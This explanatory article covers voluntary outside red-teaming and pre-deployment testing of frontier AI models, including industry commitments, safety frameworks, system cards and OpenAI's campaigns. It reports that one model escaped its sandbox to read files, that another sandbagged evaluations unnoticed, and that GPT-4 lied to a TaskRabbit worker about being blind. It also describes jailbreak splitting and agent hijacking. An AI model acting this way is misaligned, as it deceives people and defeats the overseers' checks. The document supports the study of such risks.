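# Voluntary external red-teaming and pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models

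## What outside testing before release involves

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff try to find out what the model can do and how it goes wrong. Since 2022, the leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have let outsiders take part, mostly without being legally required to. The models they test are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. An outside tester is any person or organization that tests such a model but is not employed by its developer, whether or not the developer pays for the test. Pre-deployment testing is everything staff and outsiders do to probe or measure a model before its public release, through red-teaming or evaluation.

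### Red-teaming and evaluation

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers can find and fix the weaknesses. An evaluation is a repeatable measurement of what a model can do or tends to do.

Suppose a supermarket's recipe chatbot must never suggest peanuts to a customer who has mentioned an allergy. To evaluate it, a tester writes 500 requests that each mention the allergy, sends them all and counts the recipes that contain peanuts. The tester sends the same requests to the next version of the chatbot so that the two counts are comparable. A red-teamer works without a fixed list. She might mention the allergy once, chat about holidays for twenty messages and then ask for satay, or say that the allergy was actually her brother's, or switch to Dutch. If the chatbot responds to the satay request with a peanut recipe, she has found a failure that nobody had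 thought to count, but she can't tell how many customers would encounter it. The evaluation does measure how often the chatbot fails, but only on requests that somebody thought to include.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company checks red-teaming results for quality and then turns them into automated evaluations for later models. Language models answer the same prompt differently from one try to the next, so one successful attack proves little. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, the organisers of a public red-teaming exercise required participants to show that an attack was statistically likely to work, according to CSET (2024), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University.

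The term "red team" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colour to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop exercise the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. By the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military formally used "red team" for the side that played the Soviet Union. Computer security borrowed the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began using teams to play the attacker against classified systems. A security red team may try any way in, including through the network, the building's locks or an employee who opens a malicious email.

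Red-teaming of language models tests a narrower target than earlier red-teaming did. CSET found in 2024 that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for typing hostile prompts at a model, and that attacks on the software around the model now counted as a separate kind of test. Meanwhile, testers began to count more things as failures. They used to aim for a break-in, but *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that they increasingly look for any undesired or incorrect response. Written definitions can be broader than this practice. For example, *STAR* (2024) adopts a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that covers threats to infrastructure as well as harmful outputs.

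Majumdar and colleagues object that red-teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies use it to test something they have already built. The objection is fair for pre-deployment testing, because an outsider given a nearly finished model can report that it misbehaves but is in no position to ask whether the company should have built it.

### From training to release

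Anthropic released the model Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards (some developers call it a "model card"). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 200 pages long and lets readers follow the model from training to release.

Developers first train a model on text from the internet and other sources. A second phase, post-training, turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which Anthropic calls snapshots. A tester may get one of these instead of the version later released to the public, and the two can behave differently.

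Testers use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, to learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will do badly on a virology test however much it knows, so several of the biology scores for Mythos 5.1 came from an earlier helpful-only checkpoint. Anthropic describes that checkpoint as representative of the final model, though readers cannot verify this. It adds that even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks.

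Safeguards are the measures meant to prevent harmful use: refusal training, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring. In this case, two products use the same model with different safeguards. The general public gets Claude Fable 5.1, which has strict filters on biology and computer attacks, while vetted organisations can get Mythos 5.1, which has looser ones. In Fable 5.1, a probe checks the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a second model. The system then blocks or allows the exchange based on both results.

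Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests. They had already been using the model in their daily work for some time, since models are usually in use before their public release. The company's earlier Claude Mythos Preview went into internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour, the first that Anthropic had required before internal use. Anthropic published the system card and released the model to a small number of partners six weeks later, on 7 April.

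Outside testers join during the same period, some early and some late. For Mythos 5.1, biologists and chemists worked with the earlier helpful-only checkpoint. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an evaluation organisation, examined whether the model could automate AI research. It had access for ten business days and ran three sets of tasks, but it relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, attacked the safeguards of Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they obtained one by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces and having a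 weaker model supply the parts that made it a weapon.

The developer then fixes the problems that testers found, if there is time. For GPT-6 Astra, also released in September 2026, OpenAI describes a repeated cycle in which staff and outsiders search for jailbreaks (prompts or methods that get past the safeguards) and the company fixes what they find, then reruns the old jailbreaks to check that they no longer work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites this programme as part of its evidence that Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor.

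The developer's executives decide whether to release a model. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, internal experts draft the risk assessment, colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on both the assessment and the deployment plans that depend on it. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. At OpenAI, under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The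 company was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Outside testers therefore supply evidence for a decision that other people make. METR said it had not set out to verify whether Mythos 5.1 complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The public learns about the outside work largely through the system card, which the developer writes. Anthropic printed METR's findings in METR's own words but summarised its own contractors' findings. Practice differs a good deal between companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often leave out how outsiders tested the system, and that companies frequently update a system after release without giving outsiders a chance to reassess it.

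### Who the testers are

Researchers commonly sort testers by how independent they are of the developer. First-party testers are the developer's own staff, second-party testers work under contract to the developer, as Trajectory Labs did, and third-party testers are independent. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats these as points on a spectrum and gives four reasons for wanting third-party testers: many more people can take part, they bring expertise and perspectives that a company lacks, they have no conflict of interest, and they can react quickly when a new problem appears.

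Those advantages hold best after release, when anyone with an account can test a model. Before release, the developer holds the only copies, so even the most independent organisation can test only what the developer chooses to show it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that outside evaluation in general happens when a company opts in or pays, and that the company controls the terms in both cases. In pre-deployment testing, "independent" therefore means that the outside tester designs the tests and draws the conclusions, although it still needs the developer's permission to test the model.

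Four kinds of outsider do this work:

- Recruited experts are specialists or firms that a developer engages for a defined exercise; for GPT-4o, its 2024 model, OpenAI used more than 100 people with 45 languages between them, who worked on successive checkpoints for several months, as the company reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.
- Members of the public attack models at open events, of which the best known took place at DEF CON in 2023.
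- Government institutes test on behalf of a state, chiefly the UK AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and its US counterpart, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June and changed its name again in 2026.
- Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are outside organisations that design their own tests and reach their own conclusions.

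Outside testing doesn't always fall into clear categories. An institute's staff may work with a developer's engineers for months, and the same firm may sell tests to one company and publish its own research on another.

### What they test

The highest-stakes tests assess a model's ability to cause serious harm, especially through computer attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Some of these results are easy to measure. Given known crashes in an outdated version of the Firefox browser's code, Mythos 5.1 wrote a fully working attack in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Results in biology and chemistry depend far more on judgement. Anthropic had experts develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (the level of a world-leading specialist). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated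 the model as equal to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. With panels this small, the choice of experts can affect the result as much as the model does.

When testing safeguards, testers assume the model could do harm and measure how hard it is to make it do so. This requires a different version of the model because, as OpenAI pointed out in 2024, an early model without protections helps testers assess new risks but reveals little about gaps in the protections planned for release. The firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 200 questions, half of them plainly harmful and half dual-use, meaning useful for good or ill. It extracted useful information on two of the dual-use questions. OpenAI has given the UK institute helpful-only models and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and has switched off selected protections so that the institute's team could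 probe the others one at a time.

A third group of tests examines whether the model deceives its users, exceeds its permissions or hides what it is doing when nobody has asked it to. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where tests run, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. The model's conduct also affects how far the other results can be trusted, because a capability score means less if the model can lower it unnoticed. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without its monitors noticing when its testers pushed it to, though the company had seen this mainly under instruction.

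Testers also look for everyday harms, which affect far more users: political bias, false information, bad answers about elections, and poor handling of someone who mentions suicide. The results can involve awkward trade-offs. When answering factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing still takes place in English, which is one reason to recruit testers who together speak dozens of languages.

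According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside testers concentrate on capability and increasingly on conduct, and pay comparatively little attention to how the company manages risk. This is partly because of how they connect to the model. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) observe that most third-party testers send requests to a checkpoint through an API, a software connection that returns the model's answers but shows nothing about the company. These testers cannot see whether the developer's staff monitor the model properly when they use it themselves in the weeks before release. To make such checks possible, Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

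## How outside testing became expected without a law

By mid-2023, a few leading AI companies had invited outsiders to test their models before release. Over the next ten months, developers joined governments in three public statements on safety that each treated outside testing as part of responsible development. Developers then wrote versions of this idea into their own policies. None of this was legally binding, and the later texts mostly let the company decide when it needs an outside test.

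### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted a list of voluntary commitments. The first commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The seven companies promised a detailed red-teaming programme for every major public release within scope, "including drawing on independent domain experts". The programme would focus particularly on biological, chemical and radiological risks, computer attacks, tool use, models that copy themselves, and bias.

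That promise has no qualifier such as "as appropriate", which makes it firmer than most of what followed. But it applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it didn't cover a model that only matched GPT-4. The companies also didn't specify how many outsiders would take part, how long they would have or which version of the model they would get. A developer could plausibly have met the wording by hiring a handful of specialists for a week.

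The Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) that the commitments didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. White House officials conceded that some companies were already doing some of what they had promised, according to KTVZ's news report *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. But for the first time, all seven had committed to letting outside experts test their systems before release.

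### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Unlike the July commitments, it imposed duties on companies, though only to report. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of certain powerful models give the federal government their red-team results and a description of what they had done to meet safety objectives. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

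The tests were to follow guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. Until that guidance existed, companies had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. Under this wording, a company that had run no such tests had no results to hand over, and one that had used only its own staff could comply in full. Section 4.2 did not require companies to admit outside testers. The order also required the Department of Energy to develop tools for evaluating models, including for nuclear and biological threats, but these tools are of little use before a model's release unless the developer supplies the model.

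President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. The companies' voluntary promises didn't depend on the order and stayed in place.

### The Bletchley Park statement

Three days after Biden signed the order, governments and companies issued a joint statement on testing at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Ten countries and the European Union took part, as did Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks.

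The participants made developers responsible for devising and conducting safety tests. Governments acknowledged an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models developed in their countries, both before and after deployment. This statement concerns what governments ought to do and does not oblige a company to hand over an unreleased model. A company could refuse every request for access without contradicting anything it had endorsed.

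British ministers presented the result as something stronger. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it a historic agreement to test models before and after release, and said that companies shouldn't be left to "mark their own homework". He also said that only the companies themselves had tested new models until then, although they had been inviting outsiders to do so since 2022. In the same announcement, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability.

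Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) describes four major developers as having agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to pre-deployment testing, and cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had yet to give the UK AI Safety Institute that access. Critics who wanted to hold the companies to their word could not point to a sentence in the published statement that recorded this agreement. Still, the Bletchley summit had launched the institute, so companies now faced a public body whose job was to ask for access to their models.

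### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, included companies from outside the United States. The sixteen original signatories were all seven companies from the White House list, IBM, xAI, and seven others. Those seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined later.

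In the full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the sixteen developers that signed affirm their commitment to "current best practices", the first of which is internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats". This turned the habit of a few companies into an expectation of the whole group. Because the signatories had agreed in writing that outside red-teaming was already good practice, any that skipped it would have to explain why.

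The numbered paragraphs that follow are weaker. Under paragraph I, companies' risk assessments should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or their home governments. This doesn't clearly require them to commission an outside evaluation. Under paragraph VIII, companies must explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, so a company can comply by stating that they take no part. Paragraph VII lets companies withhold information about how they carry out the first six paragraphs if they judge that publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

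The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. This left each company to address outside testing in a document it wrote alone.

### The developers' own frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what safeguards it will require when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which quotes them. The following table gives the wording on outsiders in six of them. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it uses later versions that Charnock and colleagues quote.

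| Developer | Undertaking on outsiders |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate" |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | If OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible" |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Risk assessments take in "external evaluations" "as appropriate" |
| Meta (as quoted in December 2025) | Risk assessments involve internal and, "where appropriate, external experts" |
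| Magic (as quoted in December 2025) | Staff run the evaluations, "potentially in collaboration with external advisers" |
| G42 (as quoted in December 2025) | Outsiders review the framework itself once a year |

The accountability passages METR quotes from Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI contain no promise to have outsiders test a model before release.

OpenAI promises to let outsiders measure capabilities only when a suitable tester is available, the work is feasible, and the company has decided that the release warrants deeper testing. It sets similar conditions for outside attacks on its safeguards, and adds that this testing must be of "high quality". Some flexibility is sensible, because good testers are scarce and a minor update may not be worth their time. But OpenAI sets its own release schedule, and a tight one could make almost any test infeasible.

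In its first framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, Google DeepMind planned to involve external parties "where appropriate". The wording on its current page, *Frontier Safety*, is "where required or appropriate", which leaves room for laws that didn't exist in 2024. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

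Of the frameworks in the table, only Anthropic's sets conditions that make an outside review of its risk assessment compulsory. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. At least one external reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide whether the omissions are that extensive, and the Trust can also demand a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish anything except confidential information. They examine the company's reasoning, but the policy doesn't promise them a model to test.

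### Why the companies agreed

Outside testing takes staff time, exposes trade secrets and may turn up something embarrassing, so the companies must have expected to gain from it. The most straightforward gain is that outsiders find problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' own industry body, describes outside assessors as a source of different methods and extra capacity when a company's own staff can't cover everything.

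Results from 2025 support this. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of tests by the UK and US institutes. The US institute found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Combined with a method for hijacking the agent, they let an attacker take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Anthropic changed the architecture of its safeguards after the institutes broke through successive versions. Companies have an interest in describing outside tests as productive, but they are unlikely to invent flaws in their own products. Because these findings came two years after the first commitments, they are better evidence of why companies continued outside testing than of why they first committed to it.

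Reputation was a motive from the start. In the July 2023 text, the companies accept that robust red-teaming is essential for "ensuring public confidence in AI". Before Bletchley, the UK government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, arguing in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) that transparency can increase public trust. After Seoul, a commentator at NCC Group predicted in *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI development* that the commitments would help signatories keep their customers' confidence. NCC Group sells security testing, so it had a commercial interest in the idea.

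The evidence that government customers encouraged outside testing is circumstantial. None of the three joint texts mentions public contracts, but the White House and Bletchley texts single out national security, and several signatories, including Amazon and Microsoft, sell computing services to governments. These companies have good reason to cooperate when a government asks to see their models, though nothing in the published commitments shows that a particular contract depended on their cooperation.

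Companies' influence on their rivals is easier to trace. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it had published its framework partly to give other companies something to draw on. Google DeepMind became the third frontier developer with a framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. After that, it is hard to tell whether companies were following their rivals or meeting an obligation, since the Seoul signatories had promised to publish frameworks. The influence is clearer with embedded assessments, which no joint commitment required. Charnock and colleagues report that METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company was "unilaterally committing" to the practice. OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

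Signing as a group also made each promise less of a competitive disadvantage. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic describes safety as a collective action problem in which the least careful companies set the pace if one developer pauses to add protections while the rest carry on. The same reasoning applies to outside testing, since a company that waits two weeks for testers falls less far behind if its competitors are waiting too.

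Companies also had to consider future regulation. The White House commitments were to last only until rules covering substantially the same issues came into force, and Bruce Reed, the official managing the administration's AI policy, called them "a bridge to where we need to go". Companies could hope that a good record would persuade legislators not to regulate them, or at least to copy what they already did. There is better evidence for the second outcome. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which the leading ones had already done. It is harder to establish whether any company signed in 2023 to prevent a law, because a company with that motive would be unlikely to announce it.

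### How system cards exposed the gaps

The July 2023 commitments required companies to publish a report with every significant new release in scope, covering the safety evaluations they had conducted and the results of their adversarial testing. These reports gave the public some way to tell whether a company had kept its promise to involve outsiders. The system card became the usual place for this information.

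Once companies publish system cards for successive models, readers can compare them. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 names METR and gives its findings. If the next model's card named no independent evaluator, or a rival's card had no section on outside testing, a journalist or researcher could quickly notice the omission and ask about it. Before system cards were common, readers could not tell whether a company that said nothing about outside testing had done it privately or not at all. Paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments adds to the pressure because it calls for companies to explain how outsiders took part. SB 53 later legally required large developers to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved.

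This only works if the card is published around the time of release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of model and system cards as uneven. A card can also mention "external experts" without saying who they were or how long they had. Readers can therefore use system cards to spot a complete lack of outside testing much more easily than to tell when the testing was limited.

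### Flexible rules or cheap promises

Lawyers call such undertakings soft law, meaning rules that people are expected to follow although no court will enforce them. The case for soft law here is that AI changes faster than legislatures can act. Ziosi and colleagues point out that even the formal risk management standards for AI were mostly written for narrow systems, before general-purpose models arrived. In July 2023 the White House and the companies called the evaluation of models "an open area of scientific inquiry". A statute passed that summer might have kept requiring tests that were useless a year later.

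Voluntary rules have moved quickly. Anthropic issued nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, and two chief executives publicly committed to embedded assessments within months of the first trial. Binding rules can also move quickly. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 three months after the White House commitments, and the order required the Commerce Department to update its technical thresholds regularly. Legislators can make binding rules adaptable if they are willing to delegate the details to an agency.

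A good deal of evidence supports the objection that companies accept only commitments that burden them little. The NCC Group commentator observed that the main outcomes of the Seoul summit matched what most frontier companies were already doing. The joint promises carry no penalty for breaking them, and the qualifiers in the frameworks tend to appear where an outside test might delay a release. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the center's Paul Scharre called the White House commitments a valuable first step but insisted that binding regulation had to follow.

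Anthropic's retreat from its most demanding promise also supports the objection. Its original framework committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026 it gave up the commitment to meet such standards regardless of what competitors do. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking its word, but it also supports the critics' main point that a company will keep a voluntary promise only until doing so puts it at too great a disadvantage.

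The strongest form of the objection goes too far, though, because some of what companies have accepted is burdensome, and a company that wanted only a gesture had easier options. Charnock and colleagues list the drawbacks of embedded assessments: evaluators may see valuable secrets, their findings may create legal or reputational trouble, and staff must put other work aside to help them. Anthropic let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring systems, and the employee found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about.

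The revisions can be read either way. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. That may well be true, but a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient would have made the same change. In April 2026 the company tightened its rules, giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

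Only cases in which cooperation is difficult can help settle the dispute, because both sides expect companies to cooperate when it is easy. For example, a tester might ask for two more weeks while a competitor is about to launch, or want to publish a finding that will hurt sales. The objection would look much weaker if companies usually agreed to such requests, but it would look right if access shrank whenever competition intensified. To find out, researchers would need a record of what testers asked for and what companies granted or refused. Developers hold most of that information and rarely include it in system cards.

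New laws offer another test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires independent external evaluators to conduct model evaluations, and a 2026 Illinois law requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. If a company's outside testing barely changes when such rules take effect, that would suggest that voluntary practice had already reached the level legislators wanted, or that legislators had asked for too little. A sharp increase would suggest that cost had been limiting outside testing, especially if the increase occurred only where the new rules applied. The comparison would have to start well before each law took effect, since companies may change their practice in anticipation.

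## Expert red-teaming organised by the developers

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in early 2022, when it asked them to attack DALL-E 2, its image generator, before launch. It had carried out only preliminary risk assessments for earlier systems such as GPT-3. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the method the company's staff had developed by 2024. The paper uses the term "campaign" for an effort to test one model, system or kind of problem.

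### How a campaign works

A campaign starts with threat modelling. Staff work out what could go wrong, who would suffer and who or what would cause it, drawing on early test results, the failures of previous models and the ways people are likely to use the new one. Each risk area gets a guiding question. In the natural sciences, testers ask whether the model makes dangerous work faster, cheaper or feasible for people with less training. In medicine and law, they ask whether the model has become more overconfident or invents more citations. OpenAI's staff set the first priorities because they have already seen how the model performs, and the external testers can then narrow or widen them.

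Those priorities determine whom the company recruits. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cyberattacks and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, a later image generator, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. Testers may be individuals, academic groups or specialist firms. Ahmad and colleagues also consider age, gender, education, location and language when putting a group together. If legal problems or trade secrets make it impractical to admit outsiders, staff do the testing alone.

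The company then decides which version of the model the testers get. Ahmad and colleagues compare four options:

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, without safeguards | What the model can do at an early stage | It is awkward to use and may understate the finished model's abilities |
| Unreleased, with some safeguards | How well refusals work, and what post-training has added | It is not as safe as the planned product |
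| Unreleased, with safeguards in the model and the system around it | How well some of the filters work | It may lack the monitoring and account bans that protect the product |
| Released product | How all the safeguards work together in normal use | The public already has access |

Another drawback of testing very early is that the findings may no longer apply if the company retrains the model or adds a filter the following week.

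When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often lets experts explore as they like. In a more structured campaign, it tells them which threats to test and how to present the results. The interface influences what testers find. A tester who connects through an API can send thousands of prompts automatically, while one who uses ChatGPT sees what a customer would see. OpenAI has also used a feedback platform that displays several of the model's answers side by side.

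Testers usually record the prompt, the answer, the type of problem, a risk rating and their reasons for it. OpenAI's staff compare these examples with the company's policies on what its models may do. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change what they want the model to do. During the GPT-4o campaign, for example, testers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. This could help fraudsters, and it was also a defect because the assistant should use only its preset voices. OpenAI added protections and built an evaluation that detects departures from those voices.

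OpenAI turned a few findings from the DALL-E 3 campaign into a large evaluation. Testers had found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI took their prompts in some of these areas and had GPT-4 write many more like them. A GPT-4-based classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused each bad prompt or reworded it well enough. Staff could rerun this test on later versions without calling the experts back.

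Some findings lead to a fix before release. Testers of DALL-E 2 found a category of prompts that got past its protections against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those protections before deploying the system. But Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders and the company can have different expectations of acceptable behaviour, and the company has the final say. The released product may therefore still give responses that an expert reported as harmful.

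Red-teaming can be hard on testers, because they have to think like attackers and read disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. They also note that early access can give testers an unfair advantage over rivals in research or business.

### From GPT-4 to a standing network

OpenAI reported in the GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, that it had engaged more than 50 outside experts to red-team the model, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. The experts found, among other things, that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Ahmad and colleagues report that this led OpenAI to measure whether the model could encrypt or compress a passage so that another model could recover it.

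ARC Evals, which later became METR, ran a separate test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In one task, the model messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC Evals concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. But ARC Evals couldn't train the model further for these tasks and had no access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts. The test was an early example of an outside organisation examining a specific danger with its own methods.

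In September 2023 OpenAI replaced recruitment for each launch with a standing list, the OpenAI Red Teaming Network. Its open call listed 26 fields of interest, from chemistry and cybersecurity to child safety, anthropology and linguistics. Applicants needed expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, but they didn't need experience with AI. The company promised to pay members for their time but didn't publish a rate. It would call on them when their expertise suited a project, possibly for as little as five to ten hours a year. Members worked under a non-disclosure agreement and could still publish their own research, though their work for OpenAI might remain confidential indefinitely.

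Applications to OpenAI's network closed on 1 December 2023. An early version of the page said that OpenAI might reopen them "in the near future", but in November 2026 the page still gave the 2023 closing date. OpenAI still listed the network as part of its testing process in December 2024, when it invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. For a 2026 biology bounty, it invited people from what it called a vetted list of trusted biology red-teamers. That suggests it still keeps lists of experts, though not necessarily the one it began in 2023.

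### Who does the work now

OpenAI now gives much of the most demanding work to specialist organisations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks in Astra. They had "grey-box" access, which let them see more than a customer could but not everything. When the safeguards blocked an attack, the testers learned which stage had blocked it, so they could concentrate on the weak points. OpenAI had worked with these organisations on earlier launches, which it says helped them learn its policies and improve their attacks. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested the model's biological knowledge and safeguards, and the security company Irregular tested its hacking ability.

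Anthropic uses crowd workers for some adversarial testing, in addition to its own staff and specialists such as Trajectory Labs. It finds them through data-work platforms, which must follow its standards on pay and worker wellbeing. This larger workforce looks for problems that most people can recognise, while experts work on those that need specialist knowledge.

Google has also paid outside groups to test its models. For Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, the groups designed their own methods within an assigned subject, and some built automated tests while others worked by hand. Google later wrote, in a report on the OECD's transparency site, that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a dangerous capability. After the release of Gemini 3, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, complained that Google hadn't named its outside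 testers, so readers couldn't judge how good they were.

A company with a network of red-teamers may not use it to look for unfamiliar dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 10% for open-ended red-teaming by third parties, although the developer's framework described a "strong network" of internal and external red-teamers. The developer had not committed to a process for finding new types of risk or described its outside team's methods or expertise.

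### Bounties and contests

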